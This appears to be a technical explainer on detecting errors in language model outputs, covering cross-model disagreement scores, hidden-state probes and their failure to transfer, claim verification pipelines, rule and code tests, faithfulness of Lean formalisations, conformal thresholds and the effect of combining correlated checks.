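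### Asking a second model

A second model can expose a repeated error by giving a different answer. Suppose the first model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and repeats the same wrong answer each time it is asked one of them. If the second model makes 10 of the same errors, comparing the two models' answers exposes the other 90. If it makes 60 of them, the comparison exposes only 40. The comparison also flags correct answers when the second model is wrong. If that happens on 15% of the 900 questions that the first model answers correctly, the result is 135 false alarms.

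Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

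The two figures have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the Llama model got right, while the 60% is a share of only the questions both models got wrong. Ding's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also suggests that models share some errors, since the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options as GPT models more often than chance would predict.

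Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned the comparison into a score. They measured the similarity in meaning between pairs of answers and computed

- **aleatoric uncertainty**: 1 minus the average similarity among the first model's own answers
- **total uncertainty**: 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models
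- **epistemic uncertainty**: total uncertainty minus aleatoric uncertainty

If the first model always answers "Chicago", its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If the other models always answer "Honolulu" and the similarity between the two words is 0.3, the total and epistemic uncertainty are both 0.7.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of similar size from different companies. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic uncertainty than correct ones. The difference shrank as the model's own answers varied more. Two answers from each of five models take about as much computation to generate as ten from one, so the method needn't increase the number of samples.

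The models have to differ substantially. Slightly altered copies of the first model would agree with it about as often as it agrees with itself, so the epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero even for a wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues used a second model without asking it for an answer. The second model processes the question together with the first model's response, and a probe trained on its hidden states produces an error score s₂. The final score combines this with the score s₁ from a probe on the first model:

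score = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

Labelled validation data determine the weight λ. The method needs only one pass through the second model instead of many generated responses. It raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained and tested on the same question set.

The second model's size mattered more than its family. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model alone had an AUROC of 0.825 on that model's self-consistent errors.

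| Second model | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 0.836 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.845 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.869 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.879 |

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a model that makes fewer mistakes. An operator who can run that model on every response might consider having it write the responses instead.

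### Why labels help

To train a probe, an operator labels a set of answers as correct or wrong and stores a hidden state h for each, usually from the last token at one layer. Training then finds weights w and a constant b for the rule

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weighted sum w·h measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction that best separated the two labels in training. The operator usually trains a separate probe for each layer and keeps the one that does best on held-out labelled answers. Performance can vary widely between layers. In one model tested in *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC was 0.52 at the first layer and 0.92 at the best one.

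In the earlier example where only one of 512 entries differed between the two groups, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.58. A probe that had learned which entry changed and in which direction would reach 0.98, but identifying that entry as the important one requires labels.

Cho and colleagues observed this difference in real hidden states. They tested five scores that use no labels, including the distance to the nearest cluster, on true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Across three models, the scores had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.62. A supervised method using the same models' hidden states reached 0.76 to 0.89.

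The supervised method doesn't have to be a trained classifier. Cho and colleagues used the labels to find a few informative directions, usually two to eight, and calculated the means of the correct and wrong answers. A score based on the distances to these two means performed about as well as a linear probe, as did Mahalanobis distance when it used both labelled groups. Distance from one population became useful when the operator could compare it with distance from a population of errors, much as a likelihood ratio compares two densities.

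Even a small number of labels can help. With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the two-mean method had an AUROC of 0.69 after 25 labelled examples and 0.76 after 100.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

Probes have their clearest advantage over output-based scores on common misconceptions. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA from Cho and colleagues.

| Model | The model's own judgement | Semantic entropy | Probe |
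|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

A model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it and to judge it true, so neither its answers nor its own judgement reveals the error. On more ordinary questions, the model's own judgement and the two-mean method performed similarly. For Qwen2-7B on three other collections, the model's own judgement had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, and the two-mean method had 0.91 to 0.97. An operator whose users mostly ask such questions may gain little from a probe.

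For the TruthfulQA results, Cho and colleagues passed answers written by people through the model and recorded the hidden states, so the errors were synthetic. The true answers were also longer and more cautious, which could help a probe distinguish them from the false ones. Length can't explain much, since a probe given only the length had an AUROC of 0.54. The main probe also worked on new paraphrases of the answers, but this doesn't rule out caution as a cue, because a paraphrase of a cautious answer is usually cautious too.

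A separate experiment gives some evidence that the direction found by the probe affects the answers a model writes itself. Cho and colleagues added this direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while the model answered 617 new questions. Its error rate fell from 56% to 52% when they added the direction and rose from 56% to 61% when they subtracted it. Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

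Probes also have some of the same weaknesses as the model whose hidden states they use. In the studies described earlier, they did well on high-certainty errors but poorly on associated ones. What a probe can detect also depends on the labels it is trained on. A semantic entropy probe, for example, learns to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state. It takes less compute because it avoids repeated sampling, but even a perfect probe would give ten identical wrong answers the same low score that sampling would.

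### Probes on new data

A probe trained on one set of questions can fail on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify. The average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. When they trained on several datasets and tested on one they had left out, the average rose to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-trained models but remained between 0.50 and 0.56 for three GPT-2 models.

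Training on varied data probably helps because a cue that works in only one dataset becomes less useful. In one example of this problem, probes trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.99. Cho and colleagues conclude that HaluEval contains a signal of correctness that points in a different direction.

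Another explanation is that the probes merely detected answer length, since HaluEval's correct answers are short and its false ones are longer. Even GPT-2-Medium, with only 355 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.985 on HaluEval, compared with 0.62 on SciQ. Such a small model probably lacked the facts needed to judge HaluEval's answers almost perfectly. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of the transfer averages.

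*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found a similar shortcut in RAGTruth. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into prose, compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising text, the collection's other two tasks. The researchers tested a rule that ignored the response and flagged everything from the structured-data task.

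| Detector | AUROC on all three tasks |
|---|---|
| Task rule | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, two versions | 0.733 and 0.746 |

ReDeEP, the leading method, uses attention and other internal measurements to estimate whether the model relied on the supplied document. One version had an overall AUROC of 0.73, but within single tasks it scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on structured data. The overall figure can be higher than all three because it also compares wrong responses from one task with correct responses from another. A detector can rank many of these pairs correctly just by giving higher scores to the structured-data task. That task's prompts have a distinctive data format, and a linear probe identified them perfectly.

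Hidden states still contained some information within each of the three tasks, where a simple linear probe had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69. But detectors tuned on RAGTruth had overall AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 when applied to SQuAD.

Tan and colleagues' probes transferred much better, averaging an AUROC of 0.89 on inconsistent errors when trained on one question set and tested on another. Both sets contain short factual questions, whereas RAGTruth contains long responses that must be faithful to a document. Cho and colleagues also used short answers in their joint training. These results are good evidence that probes can transfer between similar tasks, but an operator who changes the task should collect new labels and test the probe again.

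### What hidden states add to the output

An operator may not need a probe even if its AUROC is high, because a detector using information that is easier to obtain might find the same errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tests how much hidden states add to a strong detector that doesn't use them. This baseline learned from labelled errors using the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers.

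They tested two models on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to recall the identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its description, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The second used multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
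| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

A weak baseline can make a probe look more useful than it is. The multiple-choice baseline in this table includes both the chosen option and the model's full response. With only the chosen option, Llama's baseline was 0.747 and hidden states appeared to add 0.060.

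The gains on identifiers are small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. In each row, adding hidden states closed between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect AUROC, even though the absolute gains on the two tasks differ by a factor of ten or more.

The baseline for identifiers may also be unusually strong, because the same invented identifiers could appear in both the training and test data. A detector could then learn which ones were false without learning a general sign of error. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983. Li and colleagues say their data don't support an estimate of performance on identifiers the detector hasn't seen. They labelled each identifier by looking it up in a fixed catalogue, so an operator with access to the catalogue could check identifiers the same way.

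## Checks against sources, rules and tests, and how to combine checks

A catalogue of known identifiers holds information that a model's answer and hidden states may lack, so looking up an identifier can expose an error even when the identifier looks typical. For other outputs, an operator can check them with documents, written rules, test programs or proof checkers. These take more work to set up than an uncertainty score, which Kang and colleagues note doesn't depend on the internet or a second model.

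### Checking a text claim by claim

A claim verifier splits a text into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each one, and uses a language model, called the judge, to check whether the evidence supports the claim. Splitting isolates the false part of a mostly correct text. For example, "Obama, who was born in Chicago, became president in 2009" contains one false claim and one true one.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a typical splitting procedure. A language model divides each sentence into claims, replaces pronouns with names, restores missing relations of time, cause and comparison, adds context, and revises each claim so that someone could check it objectively. Models split text fairly reliably. Reviewers for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) read 410 claims and found one that misstated the original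 text and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 split passages. In five of these, the meaning had shifted slightly, so the verifier would have checked a claim that the text didn't make.

Later steps in fact-checking cause more errors. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims from the source collection to the final verdict. The claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims with evidence from the web. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged each claim as "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence".

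In one test, Pavlíček and colleagues made the evidence easy to find by searching only the passages that human annotators had selected. A single search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. The verifier still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of these cases the judge had received the complete evidence.

The judge's most common mistake was to answer "not enough information" when the annotators considered the claim settled. Sometimes the judge was just stricter than the annotators. Given evidence that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a science-fiction film, it did not conclude that the film isn't a horror film, which is defensible, since a film can be both. *Peerify* (2026) found similar strictness in verifiers that check peer reviewers' claims about scientific papers. In 83 of 150 errors, the verifier found the right passage but rejected the claim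 because the passage didn't repeat some fine detail. In another 54, it didn't find the right passage.

These mistakes mostly produce false alarms. A second test by Pavlíček and colleagues instead produced many unjustified verdicts. When the verifier had to search all of Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0. Missing evidence explains little of this drop. Of the 128 claims that had evidence, the number for which the judge received complete evidence fell from 127 to 109, but the verifier got 101 of the 128 right both times.

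Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The verifier judged 49 of these correctly with the small collections, most of which contained nothing on the claim's subject. With the whole of Wikipedia, it judged only 14 correctly and declared 48 supported or refuted. The judge apparently treated passages on the right subject as sufficient evidence, much as a co-occurrence check accepts Istanbul as the capital of Turkey. Some of the 48 verdicts may be right, because the annotators could have overlooked a relevant page.

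Pavlíček and colleagues tested systems that asked follow-up questions or chose their own searches, but the more elaborate searching did not measurably improve accuracy. With the full collections, these systems called the model roughly two to ten times as often as a single search did, and any difference in accuracy was within the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the single-search test, the judge received identical requests for 292 of the 293 claims but changed its verdict on 32. With about 100 claims in each group, the tests could also have missed a gain of several percentage points. The researchers had used all the claims to develop the system, so the results are better evidence of where errors arise than of how often a current verifier makes them.

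### Wrong sources and shared misconceptions

A source check repeats any mistakes in its source. Given the misprinted document about Obama's birthplace, for example, it would pass "Chicago" and flag "Honolulu". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a verifier that sometimes accepted ambiguous or outdated evidence, and that accepted multi-part statements after finding support for only some parts. Several false claims in AVeriTeC began on satirical or fabricated news sites, so a verifier that retrieved the original article could find such a claim supported word for word.

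Restricting the search to trusted sources reduces this risk but leaves more claims without evidence. AVeriTeC comes with an archive of web pages for each claim. Only 39 of 99 claims had an archive containing every page the annotators had cited, and the verifier's accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when it used the archives.

The judge can also make mistakes when the source is good. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examined the errors of a small verifier and found that it sometimes accepted a claim because it shared words with the document, mishandled negations and dates, or invented a justification. Typical errors are especially likely to share words with their sources. A judge may also rely on what it learned in training, and may approve an error if it learned the same false association as the model that wrote the answer.

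Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the effective number of n equally correlated measurements gives

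n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

The ten judges therefore provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Using a different kind of judge may not provide an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one decision model, another kind of automated judge. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or unclear grading criteria.

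### Checking rules

A rule check tests an output against a written constraint. Ordinary software can often do this exactly if the output is structured. For example, it can test whether a chess move is legal, whether the lines of an invoice add up, or whether a person's date of death comes after their date of birth. A rule check needs no reference population, and it flags an output that breaks the rule even if the output looks normal.

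A check on pictures or videos has to recognise what they show before it can apply a rule. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that if a video shows a baby, the baby must be in front of an adult who is watching it. The paper's system breaks the rule into parts and trains small networks to estimate whether each part, and each logical combination of parts, holds.

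A network would need examples of babies without a watching adult to learn what a violation looks like, but the training videos may contain none. Ascárate and colleagues therefore combine internal features from different videos, such as those for "baby" from one and "no adult watching" from another. They know which parts were true in each video, so they can use logic to derive the correct label for the combination.

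The system checks only the rules it has. A video of a baby playing with scissors in front of a watching adult satisfies the rule about babies. A rule that a capital must be a city in the right country flags "Nairobi" for Turkey but passes "Istanbul". A rule has to name Ankara as Turkey's capital to catch "Istanbul", so a set of such rules is a list of answers.

Rules can be too broad as well. The verifier that Pavlíček and colleagues studied applied several automatic rules to the judge's verdicts. One required extra evidence whenever a claim appeared to report someone's words. It was wrongly triggered by "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" because it treated "states" as a verb. In the test with easily found evidence, this rule overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been right. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100.

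Another rule checked whether the judge's verdict matched the judge's own assessment of the evidence. One claim was that Labor Day was incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's written reasoning correctly described the evidence as refuting the claim, but its verdict was "supported". The rule caught the contradiction and changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five cases of this kind, a rule that based the verdict on the judge's assessment of the passages would have given the right answer.

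### Running code

Programmers check code by running it on inputs for which they know the right results. This tests what the code does, so it can expose a mistake in code that looks normal, but only if a test covers the mistake. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025 but is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. Someone who forgot this exception when writing the tests would accept the function.

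Tests can also reject correct code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the existing code, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject working solutions:

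- In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task load a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem report never mentions, so many valid solutions fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests required features that the report didn't describe. One report described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests covered three.
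- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. OpenAI audited tasks that a capable model had often failed, which are the most likely to have flawed tests, so the percentage doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks.

Passing flawed tests can be a warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the problems or solutions, so a passing solution may reflect memorization rather than programming skill.

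Weak tests are more dangerous for an operator trying to catch typical errors, because they let the errors pass without warning. OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions could pass. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while human-supervised AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

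### Checking formal proofs

A proof checker leaves no untested cases. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write statements and proofs in a form that a small, trusted program can check step by step. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. However, someone has to translate the statement from ordinary language, and Lean can't check that the translation means the same thing.

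*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. A faithful translation into Lean asserts that some point x satisfies f(x) ≥ f(y) for every point y. Swapping the order of "some x" and "every y" gives the statement that for every y there is some x with f(x) ≥ f(y), which is trivially true because x can be y itself. Lean accepts proofs of both versions, and they use the same symbols.

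Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) points out that subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and that dividing by zero gives 0.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations go wrong. They collected 227 statements from university textbooks and had several systems translate them into Lean, without proofs. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. This test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly sampled cases.

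The paper's own system, GPT-5.2 with several tools, produced 198 translations that compiled, but only 131 passed the test for meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the other 67 were mistranslations, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled did not match the textbook's meaning.

In one of these, the textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity. One judge model and one of the three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10 despite this error.

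Lean's error messages helped the system correct translations that didn't compile, but many of the corrected versions had the wrong meaning.

| GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Judged faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With Lean's error messages | 203 | 127 | 76 |

The messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, so they are worth using. But they also led to more translations that compiled and were still rejected, 76 instead of 9. When a model can revise its output until it passes a check, the errors that remain are mostly ones the check can't detect.

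Newer models seem to make far fewer mistakes of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 of the two models' compiled translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and one other system classified only 4 of these as real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore reviewing some of its own work. The review had also missed about one error in six in an earlier comparison with human labels, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

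As a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, even if the check itself doesn't change. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the check misses, and f its false positive rate, the share of flags that point to real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If a check misses 10% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of correct ones, 79% of its flags are right for a model that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% are right for a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

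Mistranslation can also affect a proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate an incorrect proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, but it factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factors in its translation, and Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was wrong.

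Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in a much more important case. OpenAI recently announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time, and published a Lean version alongside the paper. To bound a certain function's derivatives, one lemma in the paper uses four extra derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it proves a weaker result by a somewhat different route. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, and they accept that Lean has verified the theorem, but they argue that mathematicians still need to review the written proof. The mismatch matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the final Lean statement translates it faithfully.

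They also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. This claim is about the worst case and doesn't predict how often ordinary translations fail.

### Guaranteed catch rates

Most checks, apart from exact tests of rules or proofs, produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold. Split conformal calibration is a method for choosing one that guarantees a minimum catch rate. It works as follows:

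1. Collect n wrong outputs that played no part in building the check.
2. Score them and sort the scores from least to most suspicious.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down.
4. Flag every new output that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 wrong outputs and a miss rate of 5%, k is 5. A new wrong output is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the other 99, assuming no ties. It falls below the threshold in only five of them, so the check catches it with a probability of 95%. This works for any score, however poor. (Sinha used the method but rounded k up, which weakens the guarantee slightly. With 600 wrong outputs, the permitted miss rate becomes 5.2%.)

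The guarantee requires the new error and the calibration errors to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same source. It fails if the operator calibrates on swapped answers and then checks a model's own mistakes, or if the model or the users' questions change.

Even when the guarantee holds, it doesn't limit the false positive rate. A program that flagged 95% of outputs at random would also catch 95% of errors. When Sinha calibrated on swapped answers, the threshold was 0.474 and the check flagged no correct answers. On HaluEval, the threshold had to fall to 0.060 to catch 95% of errors, which meant flagging every correct answer. With the target lowered to 90%, the check still flagged 99.5% of correct answers. Sinha calls the guarantee "operationally meaningless" in such cases.

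Calibrating on correct outputs instead would limit the false positive rate but leave the catch rate without a guarantee.

The guaranteed rate is also an average over all errors. If 40% of errors are typical, a check that catches 87.5% of these and 100% of the others has an overall catch rate of 95%. If the share of typical errors rises to 86%, the overall catch rate falls to 89%. This can happen when an operator puts another check in front of the calibrated one.

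### Combining two checks

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 are typical but wrong and 300 are atypical and wrong. A distance check catches 5% of the typical errors and 90% of the atypical ones, and it wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The answers that pass go to a source check, which catches 67% of the remaining errors and wrongly flags 7% of the remaining correct answers. The source check's rates match those of the language model judge that Sinha tested, and all the other numbers are invented.

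| Answers remaining | Typical errors | Other errors | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 300 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| After the distance check | 190 | 30 | 9,025 | 9,245 |
| After the source check | 63 | 10 | 8,393 | 8,466 |

The distance check reduces the error rate from 5% to 2.4%, but typical errors make up 86% of the remaining errors, up from 40%. A reader who notices that the obviously strange answers are gone might trust the rest too much. The source check then reduces wrong answers from 220 to about 73, or 0.9% of the answers that pass.

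The drawback of combining the checks is false alarms, since 1,107 of the 1,534 answers they flag are correct. Only 19% of the answers flagged by the source check are wrong, compared with 34% if it had examined all 10,000 answers, because the distance check has already removed most of the errors.

An operator with few reviewers could flag an answer only when it fails both checks. If the checks' mistakes are independent, this flags about 221 answers, 85% of which are wrong, but it catches only 188 of the 500 errors.

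### When both checks miss the same errors

The table assumes that the source check catches 67% of the errors that the distance check passes. An operator who measured the 67% on all 500 errors can't be sure that this assumption holds. The source check would miss 165 of the 500, and the final result depends on how many of these the distance check also misses.

| How the misses are related | Wrong answers that pass both checks | Share of passed answers |
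|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73 | 0.9% |
| Correlation of 0.21 | 97 | 1.1% |
| The distance check misses all 165 | 165 | 1.9% |

In the last case, the source check alone would also have missed 165 errors, so adding the distance check catches no more errors and produces about 440 more false alarms. The correlation of 0.21 is the average that Hossain and colleagues measured between judges, and the correlation between a distance check and a source check could be quite different.

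Different checks may miss the same error when the output is statistically typical. A false answer that reuses its source's words may have an ordinary representation, so a distribution-based check may miss it, and a judge that relies on word overlap may accept it too. A probe on a second model's hidden states can catch some errors that the first model repeats consistently, but both models may have learned the same misconception from similar texts. Running code or looking up a catalogue entry is less likely to fail for the same reason, because the result doesn't depend on how plausible the output seems.

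To find out how often the two checks miss the same errors, the operator can run both on a set of errors that the model made in ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. The important figure is the source check's catch rate on errors that the distance check passed, and any conformal threshold for the source check should also be set using those errors.

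A small set of labelled errors gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Suppose the operator has 100 labelled errors, the distance check passes 44 of them, and the source check misses 15 of the 44. The estimated miss rate is 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 49%. For the 220 errors in the example, that range implies that about 48 to 107 would pass both checks.
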